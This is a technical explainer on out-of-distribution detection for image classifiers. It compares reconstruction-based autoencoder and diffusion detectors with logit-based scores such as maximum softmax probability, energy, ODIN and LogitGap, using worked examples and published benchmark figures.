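A code of four numbers worked best for the chest X-rays, but the brain scans needed 16 or 32. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors on medical images, also found that datasets with more variation among the normal images tended to need a larger code. An engineer who has only healthy scans can't make a table like this one, because calculating AUROC also requires abnormal scans.

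### Simple inputs

An autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar image well because the image contains little detail. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives the extreme example of an image in which every pixel is zero. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and usually adds a constant, called a bias. If a ReLU network has no biases, every layer outputs zeros for this image, so the network rebuilds it perfectly whatever its training data were.

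The same reasoning applies to faint images. Around a given input x, a ReLU autoencoder acts as x̂ = Γx + b, where Γ is a matrix and b collects the effects of the biases. The error is then x − x̂ = (I − Γ)x − b, and its length satisfies

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, which is small when most pixels are close to zero, and ‖I − Γ‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Zhou concludes that inputs with a smaller length tend to have smaller errors. Without biases, halving the brightness of a photograph halves every error and cuts the MSE to a quarter. A camera in a dark room might then produce lower OOD scores than the same camera in daylight.

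Smoothness, like brightness, affects how well an autoencoder reconstructs an image. Fur, leaves and gravel contain too much fine detail for a short code to record, whereas a plain grey image needs only one number for its shade. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.006 with plain grey images as OOD, which means that nearly every photograph from its own distribution had a higher reconstruction error than the grey images. Random noise, which contains the most fine detail, gave an AUROC of 1.0, so a test that used only noise as OOD would have made this detector look perfect.

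Blurring has a similar effect because it removes fine detail without changing the subject. In Yamaç and colleagues' tests on degraded photographs, a VAE reconstructed clean images at 27.6 decibels and the most blurred ones at 37.0, so its squared error was about nine times lower on the blurred images. Its AUROC averaged 0.13 over seven blur tests, compared with 0.57 for the near-copying autoencoder, which reconstructed clean and blurred images about equally well.

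Simplicity also explains why swapping the ID and OOD datasets can reverse the result. Reconstruction error rises with both how detailed an image is and how unfamiliar it is. As an invented example, suppose detail contributes 10 points to the error on a photograph and 3 to the error on a house number, and unfamiliarity adds 4 to either. An autoencoder trained on photographs then has an error of 7 on house numbers and 10 on photographs, so the unfamiliar images have the lower error. If it is trained on house numbers instead, the errors are 3 on house numbers and 14 on photographs, and the unfamiliar images have the higher error.

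| Training data | Error on photographs | Error on house numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | OOD inputs score lower |
| House numbers | 10 + 4 = 14 | 3 | OOD inputs score higher |

The network reacts to unfamiliar images in both cases, but in the first case the difference in detail outweighs the reaction. Measured results follow this pattern. Yong and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.972 after training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.038 the other way round. (MNIST and FashionMNIST gave a similar reversal with binary cross-entropy, but not with squared error.)

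The same effect may explain some of the differences between MNIST digits. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, the best AUROC was 0.999 with the digit 1 as ID but only 0.778 with the digit 8. Nearly all the other digits are more complicated than a 1 but simpler than an 8. If a detector is tested with one set of images as ID and another as OOD, but not the reverse, a high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it can identify unfamiliar content, especially if the OOD images are more detailed.

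### False alarms on ID inputs

If simple OOD inputs score too low, detailed ID inputs are likely to score too high. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects the 5% that are hardest to reconstruct, which may be photographs of a cat in long grass or scans of patients with unusual but healthy anatomy.

Rare inputs are at a further disadvantage because training minimizes the average error. Suppose a change to the network would reduce the error on one ID input in 1,000 by 50 points but increase the error on each of the others by 0.1. The average would rise by about 0.05, so training would tend not to make the change, and the rare input would keep its high score.

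A narrow code can cause false alarms even on common inputs. Suppose ID inputs come in two equally common groups, (a, b, 0) and (a, 0, c), where a, b and c vary around zero by the same amount. With a code of one number, PCA keeps a, because a varies in every input while b and c each vary in only half of them. The table compares this with a code of three numbers and with an ideal network whose surface contains only the two groups.

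| Input | MSE, one-number code | MSE, three-number code | MSE, ideal surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0), ID | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1), OOD | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The one-number code discards what is distinctive about each group and gives the ID input a higher score than the OOD one, while the three-number code copies both inputs. Yamaç and colleagues call the first failure "meet preference" and prove that a linear autoencoder with too small a code behaves this way under certain conditions. In their MNIST tests, widening the code from two numbers to nine raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89, so the original code was probably too narrow. The brain scan results also suggest that a code can be too narrow, since the network with a one-number code did worse than guessing on one of the two datasets.

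No threshold works well when some OOD inputs have lower reconstruction errors than many ID inputs. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* shows several OOD digits that an autoencoder trained on 0s reconstructed better than it did at least 48% of real 0s. A threshold low enough to catch those digits would also reject about half of the ID inputs.

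### Finding the cause

A few tests can help to identify which fault a particular autoencoder has.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decode codes from outside the range of the training codes, then rebuild the images | Low errors on images that look unfamiliar | Out-of-bounds reconstruction |
| Do the same with codes between groups of training codes | Low errors on blends of two classes | Reconstruction across a gap |
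| Rebuild random noise and unrelated images | Low errors on all of them | Copying |
| Blur or darken ID images | Errors fall | Simplicity |
| Widen the code and score held-out ID inputs again | The highest errors fall sharply | A code too narrow for normal variation |

The first two tests are easy when the code has two numbers, because an engineer can check a grid of points. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest an automatic search that adjusts an image step by step to find unfamiliar images with low errors. A person still has to review the results, since some may be acceptable, like the slanted 1s.

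Testing whether an autoencoder copies any input requires several kinds of image, because success on only a few might wrongly suggest copying. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on MNIST could rebuild blank images, letters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, but not a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned the identity function. If labelled OOD examples are available, AUROC gives another clue, since copying should bring it close to 0.5. A value far below 0.5 suggests that the OOD inputs are simpler than the ID ones.

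A detector that passes every test may still fail on a kind of OOD input that nobody tested. The results also apply only to the network tested. In the MNIST experiments by Bouman and Heskes, out-of-bounds areas disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next, so an engineer should repeat the tests whenever the autoencoder is retrained.

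## Do newer reconstruction methods avoid these failures?

Newer methods avoid some of these failures, but none avoids them all. Some check the network's encoding of the input as well as its reconstruction. Others restrict what the network can reconstruct, or reconstruct a classifier's features instead of pixels. The most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to restore images from noise.

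### Measuring distance in the latent space

The two-sensor autoencoder reconstructs the readings (100, 100) perfectly, but their code, the sum of the two readings, is 200, while the training codes lie between 0 and 2. A detector that also checked the code would catch this input.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* proposes such a check. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code is from the average training code, relative to how much the training codes normally vary:

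D_M(x) = √[(E(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training codes, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each number in the code varies and how the numbers vary together. For a code of one number, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the sensor codes are spread evenly from 0 to 2, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.58, so (100, 100) is about 345 standard deviations away.

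The OOD score adds this distance to the reconstruction error ℓ:

s(x) = α × D_M(x) + β × ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

The weights α and β put the two terms on a similar scale. Each is 1 divided by the standard deviation of its term on held-out ID inputs, so setting them requires no OOD examples.

In the 2018 tests with a single MNIST digit as ID, the sum raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, even at the code width that best suited reconstruction error alone. With the digit 3 as ID, AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912. With the digit 5, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802, but that result comes from a code of only two numbers, and wider codes gave a different picture:

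| Numbers in the code (digit 5 as ID) | Reconstruction error alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 128 | 0.732 | 0.885 |
| 798 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

With 32 numbers in the code for every digit, the latent distance raised the average AUROC from 0.855 to 0.957, so it makes up for much of the harm that a moderately wide code does to reconstruction error. It fails when the code is very narrow or very wide, probably for different reasons. A code of two numbers leaves little room to separate other digits from the 5s. A code of 798 numbers has a covariance matrix with more than 300,000 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from about 5,000 training images of each digit.

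Bouman and Heskes object that an anomalous input can also have a normal code. The sensor readings (0.5, 0.7) have the same code, 1.2, as the ordinary readings (0.6, 0.6), so their latent distances are equal. The sum still catches that input through its reconstruction error, but it misses anomalies for which both terms are low. For the two-speed machine, whose sensors both read near 0.1 or both near 0.9, the average training code is 1. The input (0.5, 0.5) lies in the gap between the two groups but also has a code of 1, so both terms are zero and this OOD input gets the lowest possible score.

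An earlier method measured the distance to the nearest training code, which would avoid that mistake. But this requires searching the training set for every new input, whereas the Mahalanobis distance requires only the stored average and covariance matrix.

### Restricting what the network can rebuild

A memory module prevents the decoder from receiving unfamiliar codes. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong and colleagues (2019) train an autoencoder together with a fixed number of stored codes. For each input, the network finds the stored codes most similar to the input's own code and gives the decoder a weighted average of them. If the sensor autoencoder's stored codes were all between 0 and 2, the decoder would receive at most 2, even for an input whose own code was 200. It would then rebuild (100, 100) as (1, 1) at best, with an MSE of 9,801.

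A weighted average can still fall in a gap between groups. For example, averaging a slow code, 0.2, and a fast code, 1.8, gives 1, which the decoder turns into (0.5, 0.5). Gong and colleagues reduce this risk by setting small weights to zero, so each reconstruction uses only a few stored codes, but a blend of just two may still fall in a gap. A memory also doesn't solve the problem with simple images. If one of the stored codes produces a plain, smooth image, the network may still rebuild other plain images well.

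The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues changes the training instead, by turning the error into a probability:

p(x) = e^(−error(x)/T) / Z

T is a constant that sets how sharply probability falls as the error rises. Z is the total of the numerator over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The network therefore can't make every input probable, so training it to make ID inputs probable also raises the error on other inputs that it reconstructs well.

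Z can't be calculated exactly for images, so training repeatedly searches for inputs with low error and raises their error unless they resemble the training data. The search starts with codes and decodes them into images, because images the decoder can produce are the most likely to have low error. This training method targets out-of-bounds reconstruction, gaps and simplicity together. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, it raised AUROC from 0.175 to above 0.9.

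The search slows training and can miss areas of low reconstruction error. The method also still requires deciding which unfamiliar inputs the network should rebuild. For example, if the search finds a 1 at an unusual slant and the training set has few like it, the method may treat it as a fault.

### Rebuilding a classifier's features

Zhou identifies two conditions for reconstruction error to be a valid measure of unfamiliarity. First, the input's code must lie among the codes of ID inputs. The decoder then produces something like an ID input, so the reconstruction of an OOD input differs from the original. Second, the decoder must be able to rebuild ID inputs accurately from their codes. These conditions conflict because compressing the latent space makes unusual codes easier to spot but discards detail that the decoder needs.

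Zhou eases the conflict by rebuilding the features in a classifier's last hidden layer instead of the image. These features omit much of the detail irrelevant to the label, such as the pattern of the carpet under a cat. The encoder uses a copy of the classifier's last layer, which Zhou trains further, to turn the features into logits and then into probabilities. One decoder rebuilds the features from the logits and another rebuilds the logits from the probabilities, so neither has to recover everything lost in both steps.

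If each layer's output depends only on the layer before, the probability that an input is familiar splits into three factors:

P(familiar) = P(familiar probabilities) × P(familiar logits, given the probabilities) × P(familiar features, given the logits)

Zhou estimates the first factor from the maximum softmax probability, after dividing the logits by 100, and the other two from the reconstruction errors. For each error, the estimate is the probability that an ID input would have a larger error, based on a normal distribution fitted to the errors of held-out ID inputs.

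The second factor uses information that softmax discards. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of −3 and −6, so the probabilities alone don't determine which pair the decoder should rebuild. If ID inputs with those probabilities usually have logits near 4 and 1, the decoder will rebuild that pair, and an input with logits of −3 and −6 will have a large error.

Rebuilding features creates a new problem, however. Classifiers tend to produce weaker features for unfamiliar inputs, and weaker features tend to have smaller errors, just as faint images do. Zhou therefore divides the error by the length of the original feature vector f:

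distance = ‖f − f̂‖ / ‖f‖

Suppose an ID input has features of length 10 and an error of 2, while an OOD input has features of length 4 and an error of 1.2. The OOD input has the smaller raw error but the larger normalised distance, 0.3 compared with 0.2 for the ID input.

The next table shows the effect of each change, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and cropped images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, as the OOD data. The first row is an earlier autoencoder method, and each later row includes the changes listed above it.

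| Change | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image | 0.892 | 42.0% |
| Rebuild features instead | 0.367 | 99.5% |
| Normalise the distance | 0.986 | 5.9% |
| Restrict the codes with the classification loss | 0.991 | 3.0% |
| Rebuild layer by layer | 0.913 | 0.2% |
| Widen the bell curves to stop scores collapsing | 0.994 | 1.5% |

Using features alone made detection much worse, and most of the gain comes from normalising the distance. Zhou's abstract gives the FPR95 of 0.2% as its main result, but this is inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.913 beside it. If a threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and only 0.2% of OOD inputs, at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%, of ID-OOD pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC must be at least 0.948. At least one of the two figures is therefore wrong or follows an unusual definition. The figures in the last row are consistent with each other, so they are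 a better guide to the method's performance.

The results also depend on the classifier's design. Those in the table come from a Wide-ResNet. With a DenseNet, FPR95 on the same pair of datasets was 14.8%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and resized pictures of scenes as OOD, it was 14.6%, compared with 0.8% for another method that combines five classifiers.

Zhou attributes the difference to the classifier's confidence, because the method works best when the classifier is very sure about ID inputs. To increase confidence, Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 77% for the Wide-ResNet and from 77% to 72% for the DenseNet. Zhou's claim that the detector does not harm accuracy is true when it is added to a finished classifier, but not when the classifier is trained without weight decay to improve detection.

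This method relies on the features the classifier has learned, so it misses any difference those features don't capture. If a cat-dog classifier gives a fox the same features as a dog, the decoders receive the same input for both, and both get the same score. A pixel autoencoder might still detect the fox's colouring. Unlike a standalone autoencoder, the method also needs class labels to train the classifier and can't provide an independent check on it.

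### Restoring images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is trained on images with different amounts of random noise added, and it learns to predict either the clean image or the noise. To restore a very noisy image, it removes the noise in many small steps, and each step fills in details typical of the training data.

In *Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Graham and colleagues (2023) add noise to an image, restore it with a diffusion model, and use the difference between the original and restored images as an OOD score. Like an autoencoder's bottleneck, the noise limits how much information about the image the model can use. Light noise leaves most of the image visible, so the model can restore almost anything, while heavy noise makes it rely on what it learned from ID images. A single diffusion model can work at any noise level, whereas an autoencoder's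 code has a fixed width. The method restores each image from several noise levels and combines the results, so there is no need to find the best level.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu et al., 2023) instead covers part of the image and has a model fill it in. The detector compares the result with the original, then repeats the process with different parts covered. A model trained on faces, for example, should fill a gap in another face plausibly but may put skin or hair into a picture of a house number.

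*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared both methods with newer ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and photographs of celebrities' faces, taking each dataset in turn as ID and the other three as OOD. Across these 12 pairs, AUROC averaged 0.817 for the noise method and 0.771 for inpainting. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the noise method scored 0.944, although pixel autoencoders had scored 0.175 or less on the same pair.

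That success did not extend to every dataset. The noise method's AUROC on house numbers was 0.208 when the ID data were 64×64 ImageNet photographs, which are much more varied than CIFAR-10. Near-OOD inputs were also difficult. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the noise method scored 0.462 and inpainting 0.569.

### The training loss is a different score

Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed to detect OOD data when they used its diffusion loss as the score. Diffusion loss is the error a model minimises in training, which differs from the error of a full restoration.

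To calculate the loss in its usual form, a program adds random noise ε to an image x, which gives αx + βε, where α and β set the proportions of image and noise. The model predicts the noise in a single step, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction, ε̂, averaged over many noise levels. Subtracting the predicted noise and dividing by α gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂, whose error is

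‖x̂ − x‖² = (β/α)² × ‖ε̂ − ε‖²

At any one noise level, the loss and the error of a one-step restoration therefore carry the same information, but they weight noise levels differently. A squared error of 1 in the predicted noise becomes 0.01 in the restored image when β/α is 0.1, and 4 when β/α is 2. A full restoration differs more fundamentally because the model repeatedly processes its own output, which gives it many chances to replace unfamiliar details with familiar ones.

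Li and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against using the loss as an OOD score, but it doesn't test the methods that Graham and Liu proposed. Javid and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the choice of score matters. A score based on the probability a diffusion model assigns to an image, which is closely related to the loss, had an average AUROC of only 0.584 on their 12 pairs. However, Li and colleagues' more general objection still applies to restoration, because the model was trained only on ID data.

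### Why denoising errors can rank inputs the wrong way round

Javid and colleagues prove that even an ideal denoiser can have lower errors on OOD inputs. At a given noise level, the average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on ID inputs equals

(difficulty of OOD inputs − difficulty of ID inputs) + mismatch

Difficulty is the average error that an ideal denoiser trained on that kind of input would still make. Mismatch is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD inputs, and it is never negative. The earlier invented example of photographs and house numbers fits this formula. With photographs as ID, the sum is (3 − 10) + 4 = −3.

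Javid and colleagues also trained a denoiser on house numbers to measure both parts on real images. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, house numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch made up only 18% to 51% of the difference. This supports the explanation that these OOD images score too low because they are simple.

Gaps between groups of ID data can have the same effect. For the machine that runs either slowly or fast, heavy noise hides which speed a reading came from, so the denoiser minimizes its average error by predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Ordinary readings of (0.1, 0.1) then get an MSE of 0.16, while the impossible readings (0.5, 0.5) get an MSE of 0. Under light noise, the speed is still clear, so the denoiser restores ordinary readings accurately and pulls (0.5, 0.5) towards one of the two groups, which correctly gives the impossible readings the higher MSE.

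### Adding a measure of sensitivity

The denoiser's uncertainty about the machine's speed still provides a warning. Near (0.5, 0.5), a small change in the noisy readings can switch the more likely speed from slow to fast, but near (0.1, 0.1) the same change makes little difference. Javid and colleagues' proposed detector, DUO, combines this sensitivity with reconstruction error.

DUO adds noise to an image and then changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, both forwards and backwards. It records how a hidden layer of the denoiser responds and adds up the strength of the three main patterns of response. After repeating this at three noise levels, it combines the sensitivity with the error of a one-step restoration:

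s(x) = γ × reconstruction + (1 − γ) × sensitivity

DUO first rescales both terms using 500 held-out ID images. It must also select the hidden layer and the weight γ without OOD data, so it uses rotated and flipped ID images as substitutes. This assumes that a layer that responds to an upside-down photograph will also respond to real OOD inputs.

On the 12 pairs, AUROC averaged 0.704 for reconstruction alone, 0.856 for sensitivity alone and 0.897 for the combination. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the figures were 0.148, 0.988 and 0.986, so the improvement came entirely from sensitivity. With house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, adding reconstruction to sensitivity raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995. DUO mainly reduces the influence of reconstruction error rather than repairing it, giving it a weight of only 0.21 for CIFAR-10.

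Other recent detectors also look beyond the restored image. DiffPath follows an image's path as a diffusion model gradually turns it into noise. GEPC checks whether the model treats an image consistently when the image is rotated or flipped, and EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty about the clean image. The table compares them with DUO and the two methods from 2023. The last two columns show how many times each detector runs the network per image and how long that takes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

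| Detector | Average AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | Network runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and restore (2023) | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 350 | 3.62 |
| Inpainting (2023) | 0.771 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 16 | 0.15 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
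| DUO | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average, but its inventors ran these tests themselves, with only 500 ID and 500 OOD images per pair. Small differences, such as 0.657 against 0.642, could easily be due to chance. DUO scored only 0.544 with CIFAR-100 as ID and faces as OOD, while DiffPath scored 0.887. But DiffPath scored only 0.328 with house numbers as ID and faces as OOD, possibly because it used one model trained on faces for all 12 pairs.

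On larger or more varied images, the gap between DUO and the other detectors was wider. With faces of 256 by 256 pixels as ID and animal faces as OOD, DUO scored 0.999 and the next best detector, GEPC, scored 0.818. With the ImageNet photographs as ID, DUO scored 0.813 on pictures of textures and 0.952 on house numbers, where the noise method had scored 0.208.

An autoencoder, by comparison, needs only one run per image. At the measured speeds, checking 1,000 images one at a time would take about 53 hours with inpainting, an hour with the noise method and just under five minutes with DUO. Even DUO could check only three or four images per second this way, too slow to check every frame from an ordinary video camera. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data, which Javid and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical when those data are scarce or training is too expensive.

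## How does a detector read a warning from a classifier's outputs?

DUO runs its network 197 times to score one image. Most output-based detectors need only the classifier run that labels the image, because they compute the OOD score from that run's logits.

### The maximum softmax probability

Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K classes, sorted so that z₁ is the largest. The maximum softmax probability is

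MSP = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z₁) gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂) + … + e^−(z₁ − z_K))

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. It equals 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes, so the smallest gaps affect it most. A gap of 1 adds 0.37 to the denominator, while a gap of 7 adds only 0.0009. The OOD score is −MSP.

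Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this score in 2016 on images, text and speech. These are some of their results:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Average MSP on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Amateur film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
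| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

The film-review classifier judged whether a review was positive or negative, and the newspaper classifier labelled each word's part of speech. Weblogs were the hardest to detect, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the style of weblogs is unusually close to that of newspaper text.

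The last column shows why they warned against reading the MSP as a level of confidence. The digit classifier's average MSP was 92% on printed characters and 86% on the real digits that it mislabelled. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a small increase in one logit into a large change in probability.

### Entropy and GEN

The MSP uses only the largest probability. Entropy uses all of them:

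H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

The entropy of a classifier's output probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. The second is higher because the remaining 0.4 is split between two classes.

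In practice, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy often agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution. This equals log K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy, so it carries the same information as entropy. Its results closely followed those of the MSP.

One reason is that entropy, like the MSP, barely reacts to very small probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy that reacts to them more strongly. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the formula as

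GEN = [p₁(1 − p₁)]^γ + … + [p_k(1 − p_k)]^γ

with γ = 0.1. If a class's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its term in the entropy rises by only 0.007, but its term in GEN doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. GEN can therefore separate two predictions that both look almost certain. The sum includes only the k largest probabilities, because in a classifier with 1,000 classes the small variations in hundreds of tiny probabilities would otherwise add up.

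### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax splits probability between similar classes. Suppose a classifier of dog breeds gives logits of 9 to two similar breeds and far lower logits to the rest. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is only 0.5, even though the photograph clearly shows a familiar kind of dog. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) identifies this overlap between classes as a problem for the MSP. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposes using the negative of the largest logit, a score it calls MaxLogit. In the example, MaxLogit is −9 however many breeds share that logit. The choice of score matters less with a few distinct classes. In one test on CIFAR-10, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* reports an average AUROC of 0.901 for the MSP and 0.902 for MaxLogit.

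Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

E = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The sum is the denominator of softmax. If one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is almost equal to MaxLogit.

Consider two inputs, one with logits (9, 2, 1) and the other with (3, −4, −5). The second set is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit, so the gaps are the same and both MSPs are about 0.9988. Their energies are about −9.0 and −3.0, so the energy score treats the second input as much more likely to be OOD. Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows what softmax removes:

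log MSP = E + z₁

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. An input with energy −9.0012 and largest logit 9 has the same log MSP, −0.0012, as an input with energy −3.0012 and largest logit 3, because adding the largest logit cancels the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues give a real case in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

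"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training makes the energy measure how familiar an input is. For a training image with correct label y, the usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to y. Each training step pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y and pushes every other logit down in proportion to the probability of its class. The paper concludes that the energy of in-distribution (ID) inputs falls overall.

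However, describing energy as "provably aligned with the density of inputs" is an overstatement. Adding the same number c(x), which varies with the input x, to all of a trained classifier's logits changes its energy by −c(x) but leaves its probabilities, labels and loss the same. Training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and energy works only if the network happens to give familiar inputs higher logits. Networks often do, because they tend to produce weaker features for unfamiliar inputs and each logit is a weighted sum of features.

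With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC on texture images fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax probability but changed both the softmax and the image. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000:

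S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)/T + … + e^−(z₁ − z_K)/T)

When T is large, each exponential is close to 1 − gap/T, so the denominator is close to K − (sum of the gaps)/T. All the probabilities move close to 1/K, and the order of inputs by their highest probability depends almost entirely on the average gap. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes this from calibration, which uses a much lower temperature to make probabilities match a classifier's accuracy.

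Liang, Li and Srikant found that average gaps separated ID images from OOD ones better than the MSP did. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, for example, gave a high logit for "cat" as well, but much lower ones for vehicles. On an OOD image the logits below the largest were closer together. With four classes and invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Image | Gaps below the largest logit | MSP | S at T = 1,000 |
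|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 2, 12, 12 | 0.88 | 0.2516 |
| Unfamiliar image (OOD) | 4, 4, 4 | 0.95 | 0.2508 |

The MSP depends mainly on the dog's resemblance to a cat, so it ranks the two images in the wrong order. The high temperature corrects this by counting the large gaps in full.

ODIN's second step changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that increases the probability of the predicted class:

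x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ log S measures how much the log-probability responds to each pixel. For a small ε, the step raises log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum tended to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, so the ID scores rose more and the gap between the two groups widened. The network has to run forward, then backward to calculate the gradient, and then forward again on the changed image.

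With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang, Li and Srikant had chosen T and ε using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that they searched for ε again with each OOD dataset, and proposes a search that uses only ID data. Liang, Li and Srikant did report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but an engineer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect still has to find substitute images for tuning.

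### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the average gap directly:

LogitGap = [(z₁ − z₂) + … + (z₁ − z_K)] / (K − 1)

A small LogitGap value suggests an OOD input. At a very high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by the same quantity, so the basic form of LogitGap amounts to ODIN without the change to the image. LogitGap adds a restriction to the N largest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs and so add mostly noise. One version sets N to 20% of the number of classes. The other chooses N using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples, made by blending the features of ID images and adding noise.

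Liang, Hou and colleagues compared several output scores on two tasks. The first used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with six OOD datasets. The second used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes as the ID data and three OOD datasets. CLIP's logits measured how well an image fitted each class name.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
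|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% | 0.898 | 78.8% | 0.772 |
| MaxLogit | 48.2% | 0.899 | 77.5% | 0.770 |
| Energy | 48.3% | 0.900 | 81.6% | 0.748 |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 0.863 | – | – |
| GEN | 41.0% | 0.903 | – | – |
| LogitGap | 34.9% | 0.906 | 75.2% | 0.792 |

LogitGap scores best in every column, but its lead over the MSP is only 2.3 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet, where it still accepts three in four OOD images. The older scores do worse than their original tests suggested. In 2020, energy beat the MSP by 18 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but here it is 11 points behind. The two tests used different networks and some different OOD datasets, so energy's advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

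Liang, Hou and colleagues also offer a proof that LogitGap does at least as well as the MSP, but the proof requires a softmax temperature above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the temperature must be above 18, while the ordinary MSP uses a temperature of 1. The proof therefore doesn't explain LogitGap's gain over the MSP on CIFAR-10.

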